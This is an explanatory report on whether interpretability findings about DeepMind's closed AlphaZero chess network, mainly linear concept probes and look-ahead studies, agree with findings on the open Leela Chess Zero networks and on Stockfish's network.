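# AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero: do interpretability findings on the closed and the open chess network agree?

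## AlphaZero, Lc0 and what outsiders can examine

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from scratch, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that it beat a world-champion program in each game. This report covers its chess version. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine that volunteers built on DeepMind's published design.

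AlphaZero and Lc0 each use a neural network that learned to evaluate positions without human advice on strategy. DeepMind's researchers and their collaborators have examined AlphaZero's network, while outside researchers have studied Lc0, whose networks anyone can download. Whether a finding about one network also holds for the other depends on how similar they are, and checking it requires running the same test on both.

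### How AlphaZero chooses a move and learns

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. In a single pass over a position, the network's policy head outputs a probability for each possible next move, and its value head outputs an expected result of the game. The search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), is outside the network and calls it on many future positions before the program chooses a move.

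Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the search loop. For every move in its tree of positions, the search stores the number of visits so far (N), the average evaluation of the positions that follow (Q) and the probability that the policy head gave the move (P). Each round starts from the position on the board and follows, at every branch, the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

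where N_total counts the visits to the parent position and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search passes that value back up the path, updating Q and N as it goes. After a fixed number of rounds the program plays the most-visited move.

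*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run that began with random weights. The program played games against itself with 800 rounds of search per move. Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to those of the search and its expected result came closer to the actual outcome of the game. Because the search chose slightly better moves than the network would have chosen alone, new games were slightly better than old ones and the network could keep learning from them. The run lasted a million training steps of 4,096 positions each, and every 1,000 steps a newer copy of the network took over the self-play. Training used no human games or labels, so any idea in the network that resembles a human one was not copied from people.

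### The network that DeepMind studied

AlphaZero's network is a convolutional residual network, a design also used in image recognition. Its input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid that matches the board. Each position takes up fourteen planes. Twelve show where each side's pieces of each type stand, and two record repetitions. The stack holds the current position and the seven before it, for a total of 112 planes. The other seven planes give the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. McGrath and colleagues note that including the earlier positions improves performance only marginally.

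Twenty residual blocks follow. Each block applies two convolutions, small filters that combine the numbers at a square with those at its immediate neighbours, and adds the result to what came in:

z_l = ReLU(z_{l−1} + g_l(z_{l−1}))

Here z_l stands for the activations after block l, the numbers the network has computed for the given position by that point. The two convolutions compute the function g_l, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations in all. The value head reduces the last block's output to a single number, and the policy head turns it into 73 numbers per square, one for each way a piece might leave that square.

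*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses an AlphaZero network whose body has the same output shape as McGrath's. The last layer of the body is numbered 19 in this paper and 20 in McGrath's.

### Lc0 and its change of design

Gary Linscott, who co-wrote the leading open-source engine Stockfish, started Lc0 in 2018 by adapting Leela Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto's open Go program. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, volunteers' computers download the latest network, have it play against itself and upload the games to a server, which regularly issues new weights.

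Lc0 has had many networks, and the early ones were close to AlphaZero's. They were convolutional and grew from 6 blocks with 64 channels to 20 blocks with 256, the size of DeepMind's network. Leela Chess Zero's older technical notes list the differences. The main one is a "squeeze and excitation" layer in each block, which averages every channel over the whole board and uses the averages to rescale and shift the channels. The value head also gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and another head estimates how many moves the game has left.

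The developers also followed DeepMind's training recipe. DeepMind's full paper came out in December 2018 with game records and training pseudocode, and Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists differences between the two projects. For example, AlphaZero chose moves with deliberate randomness only in the first 15 moves of a training game, whereas Lc0 had done so throughout. After experiments that ran until about 17 December, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good". The big convolutional networks from these years are probably the closest publicly available networks to AlphaZero.

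Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023) describes how the design then changed. A contributor first rebuilt the policy head around attention, and others later replaced the whole network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, which is a piece of a word in a language model and a square of the board in Lc0. Its attention heads can move information from any token to any other in one step.

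The developers switched because a convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) attributes the older networks' trouble with ideas that span the board to this limit. The developers also added their own module, smolgen, which adjusts the attention between squares according to the whole position, so that distant squares can exchange more information in an open position than in a blocked one.

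BT1, the first transformer (August 2022), was about level with T78, the strongest convolutional network. BT4 (February 2024) was 270 points stronger than T78 on Elo, the chess rating scale, when both played on the policy head alone, without search. By the usual Elo formula, that lead gives an expected score of about 83%. BT4 has slightly fewer parameters than T78 (191 million against 195 million) and needs about 40% less computation per position. *Chessformer* reports a later transformer design that added over 100 Elo to Lc0. Leela Chess Zero now lists its description of the convolutional network under "Outdated documents".

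The studies of look-ahead use a network from the middle of this history, T82-768x15x24h, whose name gives its dimensions of 768 numbers per square, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, chose it because it was the strongest officially supported network when they began. It has about 109 million parameters and uses one token per square. Its makers trained it to imitate the search output of an earlier Lc0 network, not on its own games.

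Jenner and colleagues also altered the Lc0 network they studied. Like AlphaZero, the original takes the last eight positions as input. Inventing believable histories for artificial positions would have been awkward, so they trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history. The altered network was as strong as the original. Cruz (2025) used the same altered version in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

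### What is public

Anyone can download T82, along with larger and smaller related networks, from Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* page. The engine's code is licensed under GPL-3 and the training data under an open database licence, but Jenner and colleagues found no stated licence for the weights. A researcher who has downloaded the weights can run the network on any position, record every activation, and change one to see how the output is affected.

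DeepMind has published a good deal about AlphaZero, mostly results. It released game records and pseudocode in 2018, and McGrath and colleagues put two collections online. One shows which moves human players and AlphaZero preferred in opening positions. The other contains matrix factorisations, which break up a layer's activations into a smaller number of patterns that a person can inspect overlaid on a chessboard. Schut and colleagues turned the concepts they extracted into chess puzzles, and their paper includes an example with part of AlphaZero's search calculations.

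None of this lets an outsider run AlphaZero. *Our Favourite Open Source Chess Websites*, a page on the free chess server Lichess, states that Google did not release the weights and that the Lc0 community formed for this reason. The page dates from Lc0's early days, so it is weak evidence that the weights are still private in December 2026. Jenner and Cruz both chose Lc0, which is consistent with the weights having stayed private. Without the weights, an outsider cannot compute AlphaZero's activations for a new position, and the published factorisations only summarise activations for positions that DeepMind had already run.

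### Information that is present and information that is used

Most of the studies begin by asking what one can read off a network's activations, and the standard tool is a probe. The researcher first needs a concept, which in the probing studies is any function that gives each position a value. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and Stockfish's score for the mobility of the pieces gives a number on a scale. A probe is a small model that tries to predict this value from the activations at one layer. In the simplest case it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds everything up:

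prediction = w · z + b

The researcher fits w and b on some positions and measures the accuracy on others.

A high score means that a simple formula can extract the concept from a layer, as McGrath and colleagues explain. The input already contains the necessary information, since the position on the board settles, for example, whether a side has both bishops. Later layers can lose information about the input but cannot create any. For that reason, McGrath and colleagues also trained their probes on the raw input. Where a probe does better on a deep layer than on the input, the network has done some of the computation needed for the concept.

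The network may still not use the result. An activation could track the bishop pair only because it tracks something related, such as how many pieces remain, and the choice of move might not depend on it. McGrath and colleagues accept this limit and describe their probes as measuring correlation, not causation.

Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information it stores. Jenner and colleagues start with a "clean" position and a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that makes the best move a bad one. They run the network on the corrupted copy and save its activations. They then run it on the clean position, but replace one activation (for instance, everything the network stores for the square h4 at layer 10) with the saved version and let the rest of the run continue as normal. If the probability the network assigns to the right move collapses,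 the replaced activation carried information that the output depended on.

Jenner and Cruz measure the damage as a fall in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the right move's probability and the combined probability of all other moves. A fall of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 18%. Both also use a cruder variant of patching called ablation, which sets an activation or an attention weight to zero.

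Patching detects only information that differs between the original and corrupted positions, so what it can find depends on how the position is corrupted. Cruz adds that patching may miss effects shared by many components, and that a probe can pick up information the network does not use for its final choice.

The distinction matters most for look-ahead. A network looks ahead if, within a single pass and without MCTS, it uses information about later moves to choose the current one. These studies count a move by either player as one move, which chess players call a ply, so the "3rd move" is the first player's second. If a probe can predict the 3rd move from the activations, they contain information about that move. Look-ahead also requires that the choice of the 1st move depends on this information.

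### The main studies and three grades of agreement

Most of the evidence comes from two studies of AlphaZero and two of Lc0. The documentation of lczerolens, a code library for examining open chess networks, lists some of the other work on these networks.

| Study | Network | Method | Positions used | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero, at many points in training | Linear probes for human concepts; matrix factorisation; comparison of opening play | Positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive | Simple probes can recover many human chess concepts from the activations |
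| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero, network and MCTS together | Search for concept directions without human labels, then filters for teachability and novelty | Positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed | AlphaZero may encode concepts beyond human knowledge that grandmasters can learn |
| Jenner and colleagues | Lc0's T82, altered to ignore history | Activation patching, ablation and probes | 22,500 Lichess puzzles that T82 solves and a much smaller network does not | In some positions the network represents future best moves and its output depends on them |
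| Cruz | The same altered T82 | The same three methods | About 22,000 of those puzzles, 2,200 seven-move puzzles and 609 with alternative moves | The network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line |

The word "concept" means different things in the first two rows. McGrath and colleagues use it for a function that somebody wrote down in advance, while Schut and colleagues use it for a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of activations) that they found first and tried to interpret afterwards.

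No two rows apply the same method to both networks, so it helps to distinguish three ways a finding on one network can relate to a finding on the other. A *direct replication* applies the same method to the other network. The method will need small adjustments, since a probe takes 768 numbers per square from T82 but 256 from AlphaZero, but the concept and the kind of test have to stay the same. A replication can also fail, which would be the clearest form of conflict between the two networks.

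*Convergent evidence* comes from different methods, used on the two networks, that support the same claim. It is weaker than evidence from using the same method on both, because two methods may pick up different things that happen to share a description. If the results appear to disagree, the cause may be a difference between the methods rather than between the networks.

A finding on one network is an *untested claim* if nobody has published a comparable test on the other. Untested claims count neither for nor against agreement.

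It is much easier to check an AlphaZero finding on Lc0 than an Lc0 finding on AlphaZero. Cruz ran all his experiments on a single consumer graphics card in two days, and anyone with similar equipment can try a probe from the AlphaZero work on an Lc0 network. A patching experiment on AlphaZero requires its weights, so only DeepMind or someone it gives access to can run one as long as the weights stay private.

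## Human chess concepts probed inside AlphaZero

Although AlphaZero learned chess without human games, McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, found that simple probes can recover many familiar chess concepts from its network. They released the work as a preprint in November 2021, last revised it in August 2022, and published it in the journal PNAS in November 2022. The two versions share their method and main results, but the preprint includes some figures and a fuller discussion of the method's limits that are not in the article's main text.

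### Concepts and positions

To train a probe, researchers need the concept's value for every position in the training set. McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions and about 200 concepts, too many to label by hand, so they defined each concept as a function that a computer can evaluate.

The researchers took many of the functions from Stockfish 8, a version of the engine from before it adopted a neural network. Stockfish 8 evaluates a position by adding up terms that programmers wrote by hand, including material (the value of the pieces), imbalance (corrections for particular combinations of pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. The sum is Stockfish's total score for the position before any search. The preprint lists 93 Stockfish concepts. The researchers chose this old version so that readers could relate their results to *Game Changer*, a 2019 book about AlphaZero's games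 by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan.

They wrote another 116 functions themselves, including ones that test whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, and whether it has a pawn pinned to its king.

They picked 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human games and removed duplicate positions. Otherwise, opening positions that recur in thousands of games would turn up in both the training and the test data. They drew 100,000 of the remaining positions to train each probe, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the positions were examples of the concept. Some concepts are rare, and the smallest of these training sets had 50,363 positions.

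### The probe and its score

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and training step. Each one, written g(z_d), is a weighted sum of the activations z_d after block d. For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic function then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe trains, and the probe's weights w are those that minimise

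(g(z_d) − c(z_0))² + λ · Σ|w_i|

averaged over the training positions, where c(z_0) is the concept's true value for the position z_0. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero and so makes the probe "sparse". The researchers set its strength, λ, by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on positions left out of the fit.

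Restricting the probe to a weighted sum with few weights keeps it weak. A layer has 16,384 activations, so without a penalty the probe would have one adjustable weight for every six training positions and could fit chance patterns in the sample. A more complex probe might also compute the concept itself from the information about the pieces that remains in the activations, in which case its success would be little evidence about the network.

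For yes-or-no concepts the score is the share of correct answers on the test set, rescaled so that 50% counts as zero. For all other concepts it is the coefficient of determination, r²:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. The upper sum measures the probe's errors and the lower one measures how much the concept varies in the first place. Five invented positions, with scores in pawns, show how it works.

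| Position | Stockfish's score | Probe's prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 1.5 | 10 |

This probe has an r² of 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. A probe that gave every position the average score would get 0, and a worse one would get a negative number. Because the errors are squared, large errors lower r² disproportionately. If the probe had rated position D at +4, with the other four predictions unchanged, the squared errors would add up to 10.5 and r² would drop to −0.05.

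### What the controls rule out

A score of 0.85 is hard to judge without a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the baselines researchers have used, and McGrath and colleagues use three.

Some concepts are already easy to read with a probe on the raw input. The difference in the number of pawns, for instance, is a weighted sum of the input planes, but mobility can't be computed that way because it depends on which pieces block which others.

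Another baseline is a probe on the network at training step 0, when its weights are still random. Even random convolutions mix the input into thousands of new combinations, a few of which may happen to help a probe predict a concept. If a probe scores low on both the raw input and the random network but high on the trained one, then training has made the concept easier to read from the activations. The probe's design is the same in each case, so the comparison is good evidence for this narrow claim.

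The remaining control replaces the concept with random labels, and the probes scored zero at every layer and step. If each position gets a random label, nothing a probe learns from the training positions helps it with new ones, so even a very flexible probe would score about zero on the test set. The result suggests that nothing leaked from training to test data, but it cannot show that the probe is too simple to compute a concept on its own.

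Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a more demanding control on an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex. They shuffled the board's cells in the same random way for every position, which kept all the original information but removed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for the shuffled boards, and credited the network only with the accuracy the original probes achieved beyond that of the second set.

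### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues plot the scores for each concept as a surface over layer, from 0 to 20, and training step, from 0 to a million. They call this a what–when–where plot because it shows what concept a probe can read, when in training it becomes readable and where in the network. The edges at layer 0, which is the raw input, and step 0, which is the random network, are the baselines.

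The best-known result is that a probe after 10 blocks predicts Stockfish's total score. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 from 64,000 training steps on, about 6% of the way through the run. At 0.75, the mean squared error is a quarter of the score's variance, so the typical error is half a standard deviation. If the scores had a standard deviation of two pawns, the typical error would be one pawn. That is accurate enough to tell most winning positions from losing ones, but a strong player would often disagree with an evaluation that was off by a pawn.

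Many of the surfaces have a similar shape: scores stay low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps, after which they rise steeply through the early blocks and level off, usually by block 10. One exception is a threatened mate in one, whose score keeps rising through the later blocks. McGrath and colleagues conclude that by the middle layers the network has finished computing the concepts whose scores level off, and that the later blocks either select a move or compute something outside the list of concepts. They cannot tell which, because their concepts mostly describe the first half of the network and most of the patterns that matrix factorisation found in later layers are also unexplained.

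By contrast, probes read three of Stockfish's terms (threats, material and imbalance) best in AlphaZero's early layers and less well in later ones. For material, this decline across layers appears after about 100,000 training steps. For threats, McGrath and colleagues also report that the match with Stockfish's formula improves early in training, then worsens as AlphaZero gets stronger. Probes can read imbalance in the early layers but not in the last one.

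According to the preprint, the probes could not recover some pawn concepts at all. AlphaZero may still use them. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in a summary of the literature on probing that a failed linear probe shows only that a weighted sum of the activations at the chosen point in the network cannot recover the property.

The falling scores need the same caution. The network may have discarded the information, replaced Stockfish's version of a concept with a better one, or kept the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) demonstrated the last possibility in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. They trained a small network to compress a description of a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it learned to do almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became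 worse at telling whether White had a queen. But the rebuilt position showed this as well as before or better, so the 32 numbers must still have contained the information. A probe with two hidden layers tracked it more faithfully. The effect may be smaller in AlphaZero, whose much larger layers need far less compression, but a falling linear score alone cannot establish that the network has lost a concept.

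### The probe's largest errors

r² is an average over the whole test set, so it doesn't show which positions the probe gets wrong. McGrath and colleagues looked at the most extreme errors of their best probe for Stockfish's total score, taken from block 10 after a million steps. Their cut-off was the 99.95th percentile, which left about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. According to the PNAS text, each capture was part of an exchange.

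When Black's queen has just captured White's and White can recapture, a count of the pieces puts Black a queen ahead. Stockfish can tolerate this error in its evaluation function because its search automatically looks further whenever an exchange is under way, and so does not rely on the score in the middle of one. McGrath and colleagues say that AlphaZero's search runs to a fixed depth and may stop halfway through an exchange, so its value head would have to allow for the recapture itself. They hypothesize that the network has learned to do this, and that the probe picks up an evaluation that already includes the loss of Black's queen.

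The explanation fits all 12 cases and suggests why a probe trained to copy Stockfish would err in this direction. The evidence is still weak, because the researchers found the pattern by inspecting the worst errors. Judging its strength would require knowing how often a queen is open to capture in positions that the probe scores correctly. The network could also produce these errors without following the exchange move by move, if it assigned a lower value to an attacked queen.

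### Predicting the value head from concepts

To connect concepts with the network's output, McGrath and colleagues ran a second kind of regression that leaves the activations out. They predicted the value head's output, a number between −1 and 1, directly from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

The vector c lists the values of several concepts for a position. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is also the last step in the value head. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions at many points in AlphaZero's training.

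In the simplest version, c contains only the differences between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives that piece's value in pawns. If the pawn's weight were 0.2 and the knight's 0.6, for example, a knight would be worth three pawns, and a player who is a knight up and a pawn down would have a predicted value of tanh(0.4), or about 0.38. In the actual fits, after 128,000 steps, the piece values moved close to the usual textbook values of three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

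The other version uses six Stockfish terms, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Before training, none of the weights differs significantly from zero. The weights for material and space do by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from 32,000 on, when their probe scores also rise sharply. Imbalance gets a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon returns to almost zero.

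The two methods agree on imbalance. A linear probe cannot find it in the last layer before the heads, and it hardly helps to predict the value head's output. The probe result alone would not show that the value head makes little use of imbalance, because material also becomes harder to read in later layers but strongly predicts the value head's output. A plausible explanation is that the later layers have merged material into a broader estimate of who is winning, which is what the value head needs.

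This regression connects the concepts more closely to what the network does, but the concept values in c come from Stockfish's code, not the network. The result therefore shows that AlphaZero's evaluation rises and falls with material, but not that the value head gets information about material from the activations the probe uses.

### Changes in play over the same period

Before seeing the other results, Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero from different points in one training run. The researchers had each version play 100 games against the next. The version from 32,000 steps won every game against the one from 16,000, which in Kramnik's view had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The 64,000-step version won 79 games and lost one against the 32,000-step version, a difference he attributed mainly to king safety. He thought the 128,000-step version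 was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. The value regression shows the same order, with material first and king safety later.

Opening play changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of Black's four classical replies to 1. e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had the right concepts. The timing is consistent with this but does not show that one improvement led to the other, because a network that is improving quickly gets better at many things at once.

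AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, whereas the human range widened over the centuries. The researchers measured the spread of first moves by its entropy, which for AlphaZero fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86, equivalent to going from 20 equally likely moves to about seven. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, the entropy was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone opened with 1. e4. In top-level play, it had reached 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's preferred lines also varied between training runs, so a human concept in the network need not lead to a particular human choice.

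### What a linear probe cannot establish

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues set out three limits of their own method.

The most basic limitation is that a probe measures correlation, not whether the network uses the information. This is still the standard view. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats a successful probe as evidence that the information is present, not that the model depends on it.

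Pálsson and Björnsson measured how well a probe's accuracy reflects a concept's importance in chess. They retrained Stockfish's neural network six times, each time leaving out all positions that showed a particular concept, and had each version play 9,000 games against the normal one. The version trained without positions where only one side had a bishop pair lost about 22 Elo points. The version for the knight pair lost only 10, although probes on the normal network detected the two concepts almost equally well. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in strength was 0.69, which could easily arise by chance with so few concepts. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on an untrained network, one of the baselines in the AlphaZero study, did not improve the correlation (0.64).

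Stockfish's network is small and shallow, so these numbers do not apply directly to AlphaZero. But they show that ranking concepts by probe score can be wrong even within chess. An r² of 0.75 for the total score therefore does not measure how much AlphaZero relies on anything like that score.

The second limit is confounding, where a probe can succeed by reading something that accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) built an artificial case where they knew the concept was absent from a network's internal representation. When the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, the probe was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. As they made the concept and the task more strongly correlated in the data, the probe's accuracy rose, although the concept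 was still absent.

Such correlations are common in human games. A player who faces mate in one usually has an exposed king and is often losing already, so a probe that reads king safety would do better than chance on the mate concept. Balancing the examples does not help, because positions with and without the threat still differ in these other ways. The three baselines do not help either, because king safety is itself hard to read from the raw input and from a random network, so a probe that relied on it would pass every control. The solution is to choose the positions more carefully. Lovering and colleagues built Hex boards without a given pattern by scattering the pieces that formed it and matching everything else. In chess, one could compare positions that differ by one move of one piece.

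The third limit is the sparsity penalty, which favours concepts that a few activations capture over those spread across the board. Counting pawns, for example, takes a weight on every square where a pawn might stand, and each weight adds to the penalty. This may partly explain why the probes failed on some pawn concepts, since pawn structure depends on many squares at once. The penalty also makes it hard to compare low scores between local and spread-out concepts.

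The controls are good evidence that training made many human chess concepts readable by a simple formula, since the same kind of formula could not read them from the input or the untrained network. They do not establish whether AlphaZero uses those concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probe results only as hypotheses about what affects the output and testing them further, for example by intervening on the activations. Outsiders cannot run such tests on AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues state in the PNAS article that sharing its code, weights or activation data would be "technically infeasible at present".

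## The same probing method applied to Lc0 and other open chess networks

Outsiders cannot repeat the AlphaZero probes on the original network, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, rebuilt the method and ran it on Lc0. Their study is the closest to a direct replication of McGrath and colleagues' work, and it still appears to be the only published one that trains probes for human concepts on an Lc0 network. The preprint came out in September 2023, and a revised version appeared in *Scientific Reports* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2024).

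### Networks, concepts and probes in the Lc0 replication

Hammersborg and Strümke chose networks from Lc0's T30 family, which they describe as having the same architecture as AlphaZero, with 20 residual blocks. The Lc0 project publishes checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, so the researchers could follow a concept through training, as DeepMind had done. They used 12 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in the run, where they expected the most interesting changes.

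According to the paper's preprint, the networks receive the current position and the seven before it, like AlphaZero. The journal version instead reports using networks that see only the current position "when possible". The exact input of the probed networks is therefore unclear, but this probably matters little, since earlier positions improve AlphaZero's play only marginally.

The researchers tested eight concepts, all of them yes-or-no questions about the position:

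- whether the player to move is in check
- whether checkmate is available
- whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen
- whether the player's own queen is open to capture
- whether the player has more pieces than the opponent
- whether the player has doubled pawns (two on the same file)
- whether the opponent has doubled pawns
- whether both players have rooks on an open file

Check, the capture of the opponent's queen and a threatened mate are also among the concepts that McGrath and colleagues plot in the main text of their PNAS article. The mate concepts may not match, because Hammersborg and Strümke's list of concepts defines mate as "Checkmate is available", while a caption in the preprint describes a mate that the opponent threatens, as in the AlphaZero version.

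The probes and the score follow the AlphaZero study. The researchers tried two strengths for the sparsity penalty and reported the better score on the held-out positions, whereas McGrath and colleagues kept a separate test set. Choosing between only two strengths this way should raise the scores very little.

More importantly, Hammersborg and Strümke do not state how many positions they used for the probes or where the positions came from, and the only control they describe is a set of random labels. That control does not test whether a probe could read a concept straight from the board, as it may largely be able to do for doubled pawns or a piece count. The researchers have released their code for preparing the networks and training the probes, so others can fill these gaps.

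*Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), by the same researchers, had tried the method on smaller boards the year before. It probed two agents for four concepts, with 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions for each. The positions came from the agents' own games because no archive of human games exists for these variants.

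### How similar the Lc0 results are

Hammersborg and Strümke report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results for every concept they tested, and they name none whose curve departs from AlphaZero's. The Lc0 network first learns to represent check strongly, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. It represents concepts about pawns more strongly in its earlier layers.

Hammersborg and Strümke reached this judgement by comparing plots. They give no correlation, average difference or threshold for a failed replication. The plots can be used to compare the order in which concepts appear, but not the timing, because the number of games behind each Lc0 checkpoint varies and they could not match their checkpoints to AlphaZero's training steps. It is therefore still unknown whether Lc0 has anything like the sharp rise that many AlphaZero concepts show after about 32,000 steps.

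DeepMind has published data that could serve as a baseline for a numerical comparison. The supplement to the PNAS article by McGrath and colleagues includes a full set of plots for a second AlphaZero network, trained from a different random start. Lc0 could be called similar to AlphaZero if, with the same probe and on similar positions, its scores differed from AlphaZero's by no more than the two AlphaZero runs differ from each other.

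The larger limitation is the choice of concepts. Hammersborg and Strümke did not probe for any of Stockfish's evaluation terms, so the best-known AlphaZero result, the probe for Stockfish's total score, has no counterpart on Lc0. The falling scores for threats, material and imbalance in AlphaZero's later layers have none either. The pawn concepts in Lc0 change with depth in the same direction, but they are simple patterns, whereas threats and imbalance are elaborate formulas. The study directly replicates the AlphaZero findings for a few simple concepts, with agreement judged by eye, but the findings that involve Stockfish's terms remain untested on Lc0.

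The rest of the paper introduces a way to show which pieces a network needs. The researchers train a copy of a chess network to reproduce the original's move probabilities. Alongside it, they train a module that hides parts of the board from the copy. A penalty pushes the module to hide as much as possible. The copy cannot have used the hidden parts because it never receives them.

The guarantee is limited. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the module rated the king about to be mated as unimportant, but the king's rating rose when the researchers moved it to a less usual square. They suspect that the copy had learned to infer the king's usual position from the other pieces. The masks also describe the copy, which was trained on about two million high-level human games, so the original network may rely on different pieces.

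### A later concept study on Lc0's transformer

The nearest later work, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), relies mainly on the logit lens and does not train concept probes. It studies T82, the Lc0 transformer in which Jenner and colleagues had looked for look-ahead and trained probes for future moves. The logit lens passes the activations after a given layer directly to the policy head, skipping all later layers. The output is the move the network would rank highest if it stopped at that layer.

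Sandmann and colleagues had the resulting players compete against each other. A player that always chose its preferred move had an Elo rating of 351 with the input alone, 993 after layer 5 and 1,082 after layer 10 of the network, whose layers are numbered 0 to 14. The rating then rose to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. In the middle layers, the move ranking had almost no correlation with the final ranking.

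This resembles one of McGrath and colleagues' suggestions about AlphaZero, that the network has finished computing many concepts by block 10 and then selects a move. The resemblance is weak convergent evidence because the policy head was trained only on the last layer's activations. A poor move after layer 8 may therefore mean that the head cannot decode that layer's activations, even if they contain much of the information needed to choose a good move.

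Sandmann and colleagues also measured which human concepts, such as king safety and threats, each layer's move preferences favour. The late layers increasingly favour safer concepts over aggressive ones. This differs from the finding in AlphaZero that Stockfish's threats score becomes harder to predict from the activations of later layers. A layer can favour quiet moves while its activations still encode every threat precisely, and Stockfish's score can become harder to predict even in a network that plays very aggressively.

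The Lc0 study goes further than the AlphaZero probes by including an intervention. The researchers took puzzles that an intermediate layer had solved but the final output got wrong, and steered the network against its bias toward safe play. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles, which is evidence that the bias affects its choice of move.

### Stockfish's network

If the agreement between AlphaZero and Lc0 comes from their shared design, a very different chess network should give different results. Stockfish's network is a good test. It outputs an evaluation but no policy, and it is small and shallow because Stockfish's search calls it so often.

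Pálsson and Björnsson had already probed Stockfish's network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), before their 2024 experiments on how well probe scores reflect a concept's importance. They took most of their concepts from the older hand-written evaluation, which Stockfish 14.1 still contained alongside the network. They added simpler ones such as doubled pawns, the bishop pair and a contested open file. Their 100,000 positions came from a dataset that Lc0 had generated. The probes were linear, but with a penalty that shrinks all weights instead of setting most of them to zero.

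The probes covered only the input and the first hidden layer, because the network then splits into eight separate paths for different phases of the game. Every concept was easier to read from the first hidden layer than from the input. The probe's score more than quadrupled for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win, but hardly changed for space.

The probes for king safety and threats fitted poorly. In a separate regression that predicted the network's output from the hand-written terms, king safety had less than a quarter of the importance it has in the hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson do not conclude that king safety has no effect on the network's evaluation. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better, they found that the hand-written one often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could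 attack the king immediately. The network's evaluation of such attacks was more realistic, so a probe for the hand-written term would miss what the network had learned. A probe for threats in AlphaZero could miss what that network had learned for the same reason.

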